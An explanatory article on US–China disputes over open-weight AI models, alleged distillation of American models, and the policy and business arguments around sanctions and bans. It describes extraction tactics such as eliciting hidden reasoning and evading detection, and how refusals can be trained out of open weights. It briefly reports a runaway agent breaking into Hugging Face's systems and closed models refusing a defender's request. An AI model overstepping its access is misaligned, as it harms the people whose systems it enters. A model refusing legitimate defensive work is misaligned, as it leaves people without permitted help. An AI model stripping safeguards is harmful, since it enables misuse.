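# US–China disputes over open-weight AI models and the policy response to alleged model extraction

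## Open weights, distillation and how the dispute grew

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so that other people can run and modify the model on their own machines. Chinese companies publish some of the strongest open-weight models. Since early 2025, American AI laboratories, and later the US government, have accused several of these companies of training their models partly on answers taken without permission from American models. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation.

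The Trump administration has threatened to punish the companies while still backing open-weight models in general, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). These aims are in tension because American businesses and researchers increasingly rely on open-weight models, including Chinese ones. China's Ministry of Commerce rejects the charge and says distillation is common practice in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

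### What publishing the weights allows

Running a language model takes a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that applies them to text. Anyone who has the file can run the model without asking its developer. When the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, developers anywhere, including in the United States, could use, copy, modify and distribute it (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). Anthropic's Claude, by contrast, is a closed model. Its weights stay with Anthropic and its cloud partners, and customers send requests through an API, the interface by which software reaches a hosted model. Anthropic can refuse a request, cancel an account or withdraw the model.

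Publishing a model's weights permanently ends the developer's control over access to them. The developer can take down the original download page or put a stricter licence on its next model, but it cannot switch off copies on machines it does not own. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further to remove refusals that the developer trained into it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) therefore treats open release as multiplying the risk, since the capabilities spread beyond any single government's control. A government can still forbid companies to host or use a model, but a ban does not retrieve the copies already downloaded.

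Not everyone who can download an open-weight model has the hardware to run it. Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model at its release, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the file takes up 2.8 terabytes, far more than a desktop graphics card can hold in memory, so most people who use the model will do so through a company that hosts it. They can choose which company, including one that isn't Chinese.

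Open weights also fall short of full open source, although the press uses the two terms almost interchangeably. Source code is the readable text from which programmers build and alter ordinary software. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would be the weights together with the training code and the training data, or at least a detailed account of the data. An outsider with all of these and enough computing power could check what went into the model and build something close to it, whereas the weights alone are enough only to run the model, test it and train it further. Moonshot published some tools for efficiency and stability alongside K3's weights, but Feng noted that it had not disclosed which chips it trained on. A file of weights contains no list of training documents, so nobody can look in K3's weights to see whether Claude's answers were used to train it.

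### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Distillation began as a way to make models cheaper to run. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, building on earlier work that had compressed a large group of models into one small one. The large model is called the teacher, and the model being trained is called the student.

A school question shows how it works. A jacket costs $80 after a 20 per cent discount. What did it cost before? The worked answer is that $80 is 80 per cent of the original price, so the original price was $80 ÷ 0.8, or $100. An easy mistake is to add 20 per cent to $80, which gives $96.

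A language model writes such an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. Suppose the answer has reached the point where the price comes next, and treat each price as a single token. The teacher might assign a probability of 0.90 to 100, 0.08 to 96 and 0.02 to 64 (the result of taking the discount off a second time). An untrained student might assign 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. In its original form, distillation adjusts the student's weights until its probabilities resemble the teacher's. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, in a form equivalent to

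$$L = -\sum_{k} T_k \log S_k = H(T) + D_{\text{KL}}(T \,\|\, S)$$

Here $k$ runs over every token in the vocabulary, $T_k$ is the probability that the teacher gives to token $k$ after the question and the answer so far, and $S_k$ is the student's probability for the same token. The term $H(T)$, the entropy of the teacher's distribution, does not depend on the student. What training can reduce is the second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

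$$D_{\text{KL}}(T \,\|\, S) = \sum_{k} T_k \log \frac{T_k}{S_k}$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Using natural logarithms, it starts at about 0.80 for the jacket and falls to about 0.01 if training moves the student's probabilities to 0.85, 0.11 and 0.04.

The relative probabilities that a teacher model assigns to wrong answers carry information about how it generalises, which a bare label leaves out. Hinton and colleagues gave the example of an image classifier that has a very small chance of mistaking a BMW for a garbage truck, and a far smaller one of mistaking it for a carrot. In their test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it also had to match the large one's probabilities, which the researchers had softened so that the very small ones counted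 for more. They then removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they corrected a single setting, the student still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test.

All of this requires the teacher's full probabilities, which in practice usually means holding its weights. A developer that holds them can also train the student to match the teacher's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Swift and Psounis (2026), in *KDFP*, tried both on an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, using a teacher twice that size. Matching output probabilities alone left the student's average score on nine benchmarks unchanged at about 0.42. Their fuller method, which also used the activations, raised it to about 0.44. The gain is modest and the models are tiny by current standards, but the extra signal came from activations, which API customers cannot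 see.

### Training on sampled answers

An API normally returns text. A developer without the weights can send the jacket question to the teacher, receive the worked answer and train the student to predict that answer token by token. Where the price appears, the student learns only that the next token was 100, not the probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02 that the teacher gave to the alternatives. Swift and Psounis call methods that rely on inputs and outputs "black-box" distillation, and note that only these methods are possible when the teacher is proprietary.

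The developer can recover some of what is lost by sending more requests. If it asks the same question a hundred times, roughly ninety answers will end in 100 and eight in 96, and the average loss over those answers approaches the first formula above. In practice, it is usually better to discard wrong answers and use the requests for new questions. Either way, the method needs many requests, so companies measure these campaigns in exchanges, each consisting of one request and its answer.

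The steps are more useful for training a student model than the answer alone. A student that sees only "$100" learns about one jacket, but one that also sees the division by 0.8 can learn a method that works for other discounts. Developers therefore value reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer, and providers often hide or summarise them. Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, got around this by giving Claude a finished response and asking it to write out the reasoning that might have led to it.

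Some published research describes ordinary distillation. A Reuters review of Chinese documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, used a second OpenAI model to translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples. They then used these examples to further train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

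A student model that copies a teacher's finished answers doesn't learn how to recover from its own false starts. Song and Zheng illustrate this with a mathematical solution similar to this one. Suppose the student begins, "20 per cent of 80 is 16." The teacher's answer doesn't include that step, so it doesn't show how to recover from it. A developer with the teacher's weights can use the teacher to score each possible next token after the student's false start, which Song and Zheng call on-policy distillation. A developer with only API access can prompt the teacher to evaluate the student's attempt.

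### Using the teacher as a grader

In this form the student writes the answers and the teacher marks them, often against a rubric, a list of criteria for the question at hand. *RubricArmor* (2026) sets out the simplest scoring rule:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{criteria met}}{\text{criteria in the rubric}}$$

The grader passes or fails the answer on each criterion, and all criteria count equally. A rubric for the jacket problem might have four criteria: the answer treats $80 as 80 per cent of the old price, divides by 0.8, arrives at 100 and gives the result in dollars. The attempt that ends in $96 meets only the last criterion and scores 0.25. An attempt that sets up the division correctly but gets $110 scores 0.75. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The teacher's judgement therefore shapes what the student learns, even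 though the student never sees a model answer.

Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek had used Claude for tasks including rubric-based grading, in which one model scores another's answers against set criteria. A grading model is more useful for essays, explanations or research tasks than for sums, which a few lines of code can check. Grading is expensive because every new attempt needs marking, and Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that developers often pay for proprietary APIs to do it. Their results suggest that developers may be able to use a small model instead. On science questions, a student model trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge reached a rubric score of 0.643. One trained with an 8-billion-parameter judge reached 0.594, and the marking took more than ten times as long.

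### Routine and unauthorised distillation

Laboratories regularly distil their own models, mostly to save money. A large model is expensive to run for every customer, and a small one trained on its outputs can keep much of the quality at lower cost. In a speech-recognition test by Hinton and colleagues, ten models averaged together classified 61.1 per cent of sound frames correctly, against 58.9 per cent for one model. A single model distilled from those ten reached 60.8 per cent. Anthropic, one of the accusers, calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and says leading laboratories routinely apply it to their own models.

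Distillation works the same way when another company owns the teacher model, but it may lack that company's permission. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without its consent, as AsiaOne reported. Anthropic also does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese laboratory that uses Claude through a reseller breaks that restriction too. Distillation that breaks the teacher's terms of use is unauthorised. American officials prefer to call it "theft" or an "attack", which implies that it is unlawful, but that is a separate question.

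The administration draws the line slightly differently. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, has defended "legitimate" distillation that produces smaller, more efficient models and condemned the "large-scale, covert" kind. Axios took this to mean that small-scale or authorised distillation is acceptable, while industrial-scale distillation through fraudulent accounts, evasive access or breaches of terms is not. However, distillation can be small-scale and still unauthorised. The Shanghai researchers used a few thousand answers and described their work in a paper, which is neither large-scale nor covert, but they were improving a model that competes with OpenAI's. OpenAI's terms might well prohibit that, but Kratsios's wording does not clearly rule it out.

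### How the dispute grew

- January 2025: DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1, which Mahmood, in written testimony to the House committee on China, later described as the product of the first highly publicised "distillation attack".
- February 2026: OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling American models in a memo to the same committee, as the Taipei Times (2026) reported, and Anthropic followed on 23 February with accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax.
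- 16 July 2026: Moonshot released Kimi K3, by CSET's dating, and published its weights on 27 July.
- 22 July 2026: Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable to develop K3, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the prospect of sanctions, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*.
- September 2026: Three US security agencies named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).
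- 16 November 2026: The Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using restricted American chips remotely through data centres in third countries, as Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reported.

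## The case for penalising unauthorised distillation

The US officials who threaten Chinese developers with penalties want to penalise companies that covertly copy American models on a large scale, but they do not propose to outlaw distillation. Supporters of penalties argue that such copying weakens the incentive to fund research, gets round controls on chip exports and produces models without the original's safeguards. They also argue that developers will keep copying models for as long as it is profitable.

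### The official position

Kratsios wrote on X on 22 July 2026 that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. According to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026), he added that the company had built an internal platform to switch quickly between ways of reaching US models and avoid detection. Chow (2026) pointed out in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3.

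A day earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told Fox Business that the administration supported open-source models but opposed the theft of intellectual property, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). In an X post that week, quoted by Axios, he put sanctions and the Entity List "on the table" for Chinese firms that "conduct covert, industrial-scale distillation attacks that cross the line into IP theft". Exporters need a licence to send US-controlled goods, software and technology to foreign parties on the Entity List, which the Commerce Department maintains.

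Neither official targets ordinary distillation. Kratsios objects to distillation that is secret and large-scale. Bessent adds intellectual property theft, a condition that is hard to meet because it is not settled whether anyone owns a model's answers. Fedasiuk (2026), a former State Department adviser, would set the line at fraud in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, meaning invented identities and systems built to evade detection. Under his test, a company that trained on the open internet, or distilled a model with the developer's permission, would be competing fairly. His test is probably the easiest to apply, since an investigator can look for false accounts without first deciding how large a campaign has to be.

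The government had already taken the accusation abroad in the spring. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, Kratsios's office issued a memo on 23 April that promised to share information with American laboratories and to "explore a range of measures" against foreign distillers. Satter (2026) reported for Reuters that the State Department sent a cable to its posts worldwide the next day, telling diplomats to raise the issue with foreign governments. The department named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a separate démarche, a formal diplomatic message, for delivery to Beijing. It also wanted to warn of the risks of using models distilled from American ones and to prepare for possible follow-up. The warning goes beyond accusing the developers because it discourages other countries from using their products.

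### Paying for research that a rival can copy

A laboratory has to pay for research and training before it earns anything from a model. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, cite data from the research group Epoch AI suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic alone have spent $18 billion on computing power for research and development since 2024. The companies must recover such sums through subscriptions and API fees. A competitor that trains on their models' answers avoids part of the spending, so it can charge less or publish the weights for free.

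Suppose a laboratory spends $2 billion developing a model and sells 100 million annual subscriptions, each costing $10 to serve. It has to charge $30 to break even. A rival that distils a comparable model for $200 million breaks even at $12. If competition pushes the price down to $12, the first laboratory loses $1.8 billion, and its investors have less reason to pay for the next model. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* describes the practice as a large-scale subsidy of the world AI market at American developers' expense.

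On this view, part of Chinese firms' apparent efficiency came from American spending. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the three US security agencies that issued the September advisory made this point about DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million, writing that it leaves out the cost of data acquired through distillation.

How much a rival saves is less certain. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. Wildeford and Bearman, who also favour penalties, concede that the size of the effect is "unclear and disputed", because another model's outputs can interact badly with a developer's existing training and don't always improve the result. The State Department claimed that distilled models match the originals only on select benchmarks and fall short of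 their full performance. If customers notice the difference, the copy takes less business from the original. Neither Just Security nor Wildeford and Bearman name a laboratory that has cut its research because of copying, so the loss of incentive is still a prediction, though a reasonable one.

### Getting round the chip controls

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to limit China's computing power. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the American share of the world's high-end AI computing power at about 74 per cent and China's at 14 per cent. Training a leading model from scratch takes a great deal of computing power, so a shortage of chips should lead to weaker models.

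In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that distillation takes much less computing power than training a model from scratch. He said this lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would ordinarily allow, and so "partially evade chip bans". In his view, distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it.

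Supporters see the main danger in military use, where a few months may matter a good deal if governments adopt new models quickly. Just Security cites Jamestown Foundation research that documented dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. Wildeford and Bearman cite an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in which Russian developers adapt Chinese open-weight models for use in Ukraine. These findings show that armies want the models, but not how much worse the models would be without distillation.

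Anthropic's *2028* (2026) estimated that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed the loopholes in chip controls and stopped distillation. The estimate does not separate the effects of the two measures.

Supporters also worry that Washington will misread Chinese progress. If a Chinese laboratory with few advanced chips releases an excellent model, people may conclude that export controls have failed, even if the laboratory borrowed heavily from models trained on American chips. Anthropic made this argument in February. Wildeford and Bearman compare the mistake to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American policymakers wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had overtaken them in long-range missiles. The argument is plausible, but it can also be used to dismiss any evidence against the controls, since weak Chinese models would be taken as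 proof that the controls work and strong ones as proof of cheating. Avoiding this requires a separate estimate of how much distillation contributes to the models' performance.

### Safeguards that do not come with the answers

The provider of a closed model can limit misuse by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and by monitoring how customers use it and cutting some of them off. A developer that trains a model on Claude's answers to programming questions copies neither safeguard. The monitoring is part of Anthropic's service rather than Claude's answers, and the training data includes refusals only if the developer asks dangerous questions and keeps the refusals it gets. Anthropic therefore considered distilled models "unlikely to retain those safeguards". The developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, but once it publishes the weights, other people can train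 the refusals away.

The State Department's cable went further, alleging that the campaigns "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. But the mechanism just described can also remove these protocols unintentionally, if a developer is interested only in programming.

Wildeford and Bearman add a risk that affects even people who never use a Chinese model. Several AI companies judge whether a release is safe by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what is already available. A capable Chinese model with weak safeguards raises that baseline, so an American company can justify a riskier release. Companies may also be less willing to pay for safeguards that someone downstream can remove.

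The safety argument is the weakest reason to penalise distillation in particular. A company that trained its model without unauthorised distillation but spent little on safety would create the same problem. US government tests found that a DeepSeek model complied with malicious requests far more often than American models did, but the results don't show whether distillation was the cause. Amodei himself proposes to address misuse through mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, wherever they come from. Penalties for distillation help only to the extent that they make poorly protected models less capable than they would otherwise be.

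### Making it cost more than it pays

American laboratories already ban the accounts they catch. Just Security argues that this doesn't change the incentive, because a Chinese developer gains a lot from distillation and faces almost no legal or commercial consequences. Put as an inequality, a developer that cares only about money will go on distilling as long as

$$B > c + pF$$

where $B$ is what the answers are worth to it, $c$ is what it costs to collect them, $p$ is the probability that a government identifies and penalises the developer, and $F$ is the cost of the penalty. Suppose the answers save $50 million of research and cost $5 million to collect. With no penalty the developer comes out $45 million ahead. A 20 per cent chance of losing $300 million adds an expected cost of $60 million and makes the campaign a bad bet.

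Company defences mainly raise $c$, and so far they don't seem to have raised it enough. Anthropic reported that its bans led to new accounts, and that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic there within 24 hours. The September advisory describes operators who switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one, according to The Next Web.

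The penalty also has to depend on whether the developer stops, because a company that Washington will punish either way gains nothing by stopping. Just Security therefore proposes starting with the Entity List, then targeting individuals and the services that resell access, and imposing full blocking sanctions on the laboratories only if they persist. Each step would have stated conditions for easing the pressure. A later Just Security article applies the same reasoning to a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April. The bill would allow but not require the president to block the property of companies that extract American models, and Just Security argues that this discretion gives him leverage.

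The Commerce Department put Zhipu AI, now known as Z.AI, on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. According to The Next Web's account of the advisory, the agencies accuse the company of taking billions of tokens from Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. If they are right, the listing did not deter it. Supporters of penalties can answer that the listing had nothing to do with distillation, so Z.AI had no reason to expect that stopping distillation would get it removed. Even so, the case suggests that a listing alone doesn't cut off a company's access to American models.

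Fedasiuk expects sanctions to make unauthorised distillation slower, more expensive and smaller in scale, but not to stop a determined laboratory, which could buy answers through intermediaries in third countries. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the April plan, which emphasised information sharing, would frighten Chinese laboratories at all.

### Sanctions, chips or shared defences

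People who accept most of this still disagree about what to do first. Wildeford and Bearman want the government to use the Entity List and the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a 2022 law that provides for sanctions over serious trade-secret theft. Dmitri Alperovitch, who co-founded the security company CrowdStrike and now chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, has called distillation "theft" and part of the reason for China's rapid progress. Yet his first request to the House committee on China in April was to "hold the line on export controls and close the loopholes", according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026). Amodei's July statement also puts chips first and distillation second.

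Part of the administration's record is hard to reconcile with Alperovitch and Amodei's priority. In January 2026 it eased its licensing policy for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese commercial buyers, from presuming refusal to deciding case by case. The November rule on remote access to restricted chips is closer to what they want.

The security agencies recommended defences such as better detection and more intelligence sharing between companies, and suggested that providers quietly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Helen Toner, who leads CSET and once sat on OpenAI's board, also prefers shared defences. In Toner (2026), *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, she found the evidence of extraction strong but noted that nobody can steal a whole model this way. Spies and hackers can take weights, research secrets and chip designs, and she fears that a narrow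 campaign against distillation would divert resources from stopping them. Tighter checks on customers would also affect honest ones. She would rather help companies share threat intelligence and monitor misuse in general, which is useful against several dangers.

When reporters asked in July whether distillation was a technical or a policy problem, Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, one of the accusing companies, called it "definitely a technical issue". Just Security has responded to proposals to treat it that way by arguing that defences don't deter. Some of the disagreement comes from different fears. Someone who mainly fears a stronger Chinese military will prioritise restricting chips, because every way of building a model, including distillation, needs computing power. There is more reason to target the copying itself if the main fear is that American companies will lose revenue.

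### What the accusers stand to gain

Anthropic sells access to closed models, and cheap open-weight rivals threaten that business. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, suggested that the company was using safety concerns to shield itself from competition (Quartz, 2026). Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. He also said a ban would not address his main fears, because terrorists and hackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses, and the most dangerous Chinese model might be one that its developer never publishes and gives only to the army.

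Anthropic denies wanting a ban, but it still has a commercial interest in the measures Amodei supports. Fewer chips for Chinese laboratories and a crackdown on distillation would also hold back Anthropic's competitors. A company can profit from a policy and still be right about it, but its account of the facts needs to be checked independently.

The administration is not an obvious ally of Anthropic, and Kratsios had little reason to do the company a favour when he took its side in July. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February after a dispute over access to its leading model, and in the summer export controls forced Fable and another model, Mythos, offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

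Critics also say Anthropic is poorly placed to complain because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Fedasiuk counters that the settlement shows authors could sue Anthropic in an American court and get paid, whereas he sees no court in which Moonshot will pay Anthropic anything. Just Security bases the case for government action on national security and does not claim that the American companies are innocent.

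Fedasiuk is nonetheless wary of his own side's evidence. In August, a month before the agencies published their advisory, he wrote that the accusing laboratories had attributed these campaigns through their own internal investigations. He wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, or an equivalent independent body to be able to verify accusations itself. He also expects the laboratories to secure their APIs, which he calls "embarrassingly porous", before they rely on sanctions.

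## The case for keeping Chinese open-weight models available

The threats against Moonshot alarmed many American companies that use Chinese models. On 20 July 2026, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reported that K3 had revived earlier efforts inside the administration to restrict such models. The White House had considered an executive order that would let US companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee security. A White House official dismissed the reports as speculation, and no general ban had followed by early December 2026. But within four days of the Axios story, two groups of companies had written open letters to try to prevent a ban.

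### The two letters

The first came from the Little Tech Association, a new trade group for startups and their early investors, which wrote to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kratsios on 22 July (Constantin, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*, 2026). The Chinese technology site Huxiu counted 179 signatories in *中国开放权重与美国AI产业* (2026). The press called them "nearly 200 US startups", which is slightly inaccurate because the best-known signatories are Y Combinator, an investor in startups, and Proton, a Swiss privacy company.

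These signatories want the government to adopt targeted safeguards, based on what a model can do, who uses it and how, instead of a broad ban. They accept that China publishes strong models as a competitive strategy, and they see this as a reason for the United States to build its own open-weight models while keeping access to the Chinese ones.

Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other organisations published the second letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July. They ask policymakers to help startups and researchers get computing power, to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defend distillation as a common technique and propose dealing with unlawful extraction through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks".

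The second letter doesn't directly mention China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. A government could ban Chinese models, pay for American ones and plausibly say it had followed most of the letter's advice. Huxiu interprets the letter roughly this way, as a plea not to set a precedent against open weights in general.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was more direct, telling Axios that people should use good Chinese open models and that learning from other AIs is part of how intelligence develops, according to Huxiu's *35家公司联名* (2026). When he shared the letter on X, he wrote that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity, accelerate innovation and diffusion, and enable sovereignty" (Fortune, 2026). His remark about learning from other AIs goes further than the letter because it does not distinguish between distillation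 with and without permission.

The letter's original signatories did not include OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and Tom's Hardware reported that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. An early commentary, Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), suggested that the three companies had stayed away because the letter advises customers to replace expensive closed models wherever a cheaper one will do. That explanation no longer fit OpenAI and Google once they signed. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) listed OpenAI among 32 signatories within a day, and Google signed over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August, the page for Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 names, including Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

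OpenAI could sign the letter without withdrawing its accusations against DeepSeek, because the signatories also object to unlawful extraction. Signing was also easier because they never say where lawful distillation ends, an omission that Huxiu criticised.

### What a company saves

Chinese models cost 60 to 90 per cent less than their US competitors, according to *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46%* (Park, 2026), which draws on a CNBC investigation. Huxiu mentions an American company that saved millions of dollars within months by moving from Claude to DeepSeek.

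Suppose a company spends $50,000 a month on a closed American model to sort customers' emails. At those discounts, the same number of tokens from a Chinese open model would cost between $5,000 and $20,000. If the Chinese model needed twice as many tokens for the same job, the bill would be between $10,000 and $40,000.

The cheaper model may also make more mistakes. One way to handle this is to try it first, check each result and send the failures to the closed model. Let $p_o$ and $p_c$ be the cost of one job on the open and the closed model, $k$ the cost of a check and $s$ the share of jobs that the open model gets right. If the closed model always succeeds, the average cost of a job is

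$$p_o + k + (1 - s)\,p_c$$

This is less than $p_c$, the cost of using the closed model for everything, whenever

$$s > \frac{p_o + k}{p_c}$$

If the closed model costs 10 cents per email, the open one 2.5 cents and a check half a cent, the company saves money when the open model gets more than 30 per cent of the emails right. At 80 per cent, the average cost is 5 cents per email, half the closed model's price.

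The result depends heavily on the cost of checking the model's work. A misfiled email is easy to spot, but a lawyer may need an hour to find a mistake in a contract, and that hour would cost far more than the tokens. This is probably why companies tend to move routine work first. Fortune (2026) reports that DoorDash, the delivery company, plans to send routine analytics to Chinese open-weight models and keep its most sensitive work with a US provider.

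### Control, competition and inspection

In their letter, Nvidia and Microsoft present open weights as a way for customers to keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. Huxiu points out that an application company may spend months writing prompts and tests for a particular closed model, and has to redo much of that work when the provider changes or withdraws it. The summer's export controls on Fable and Mythos showed that this risk was real. Fortune reported that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand warned such uncertainty would lead customers abroad to adopt Chinese or other foreign models as a hedge.

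Privacy is a weaker argument for the largest models. A company that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send its data to anyone, but most users of K3 will rent it from a host, which then receives their data. DoorDash also plans to keep its sensitive work on a closed model, which is the opposite of what one would expect if companies chose open models for privacy.

The startups worry most about what closed providers would charge without competition from Chinese open models. Suhail Doshi, founder of the AI infrastructure company Particle, said a ban would benefit providers such as Anthropic because startups would have to pay them more, according to The Standard's *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration*. The association's letter calls the extra cost an "intelligence tax". Amjad Masad, who runs the programming platform Replit, says that banning Chinese open models amounts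 to banning all open models. That is an exaggeration, since American and European companies also publish weights, but a ban would remove the strongest competitors.

Anthropic says it opposes a ban on open-weight models. In Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), a critic replies that the company would instead ban everything that makes the models good. Restrictions on chips and distillation would leave the models legal but would probably make them weaker.

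Nvidia and Microsoft also argue that openness improves safety because many researchers can examine a model and find its flaws, as they do with open-source software. The analogy is imperfect because, as Huxiu objects, nobody can read billions of parameters line by line the way a programmer reads source code. But researchers with the weights can retrain a model, study its internal activations and repeat a test on exactly the same version, none of which an ordinary API allows.

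In July, Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, to analyse a break-in to its systems by a runaway OpenAI agent. It had first tried closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker, according to Huxiu. The incident supports the letter's claim that defenders need capable models they control. However, an attacker could also use a model that accepts such requests.

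### Use outside the United States

The Little Tech Association argues that barring American companies from downloading Chinese models would not stop the models from spreading in other markets. A startup in Berlin could keep using K3 for a fraction of what its competitor in Boston paid for a closed model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, adds in *Openness Made All of This Possible* that restrictions would make the models opaque to Americans while leaving them available to everyone else.

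That objection depends on how Congress or the administration writes the rule. A ban on commercial hosting could exempt security researchers and government testers, who could then continue to study the models. The point about foreign markets is harder to answer if the aim is to limit the models' influence worldwide. It matters less if the aim is to keep them out of sensitive American systems, which is the narrower goal of some proposed limits on government purchasing.

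### How much American companies depend on Chinese models

The startups' case rests partly on how many companies already use these models. Most of the reported figures come from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use many companies' models through one API. These figures appear in Park's article, eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026), an August article from Fortune (2026), and *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, a post on an investor's blog (Tunguz, 2026).

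| Source | Share of OpenRouter tokens | Whose tokens, and which models | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park, citing CNBC | 46% | US companies' tokens, Chinese models | Highest week up to mid-2026 |
| eWeek, citing GuruFocus | 63% | US companies' tokens, Chinese models | First week of July 2026 |
| Fortune | 58% | US companies' tokens, Chinese models | Mid-July 2026 |
| eWeek, citing Bloomberg | About 60% | US companies' tokens, Chinese models | July 2026 |
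| Fortune | More than 60% | All users' tokens, Chinese models | August 2026 |
| Tunguz | 69.1% | All users' tokens, open-weight models from any country | One week in mid-2026 |

Timing probably explains most of the gap between 46 and 60 per cent. The share was rising quickly, from below 10 per cent a year earlier by GuruFocus's estimate, so a few weeks could make a large difference. But Fortune and GuruFocus must also have counted differently, because Fortune called 58 per cent a record in mid-July, when GuruFocus had already put the share at 63 per cent.

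OpenRouter's figures alone can't show what share of all American AI use goes to Chinese models. Unlike the Nielsen television ratings, to which Fortune compares it, OpenRouter doesn't use a sample chosen to represent the public. Its customers are self-selected, and the service appeals to developers who want to compare prices and switch models. The figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or through a cloud provider, and these include many large customers. That omission tends to overstate the Chinese share, but the figures also leave out companies that run Chinese weights on their own machines, which understates it.

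Token counts are also a poor measure of spending. Suppose Chinese models process 60 of every 100 tokens, and their tokens cost 75 per cent less than other models' tokens. If the other models' tokens cost $1 each, customers spend $15 on Chinese models and $40 on the others, so the Chinese share of spending is about 27 per cent. Across Park's range of discounts, that share runs from about 13 to 38 per cent. Companies may be using Chinese models for a lot of cheap work while paying most of their money to American laboratories.

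The other widely quoted number is from Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), who estimated that 80 per cent of the open-source AI startups that pitch to his firm build on Chinese models, according to Huxiu. The estimate covers only startups that use open models and pitch to this one firm. If a quarter of all startups pitching to the firm used open models, those building on Chinese models would be 20 per cent of the total.

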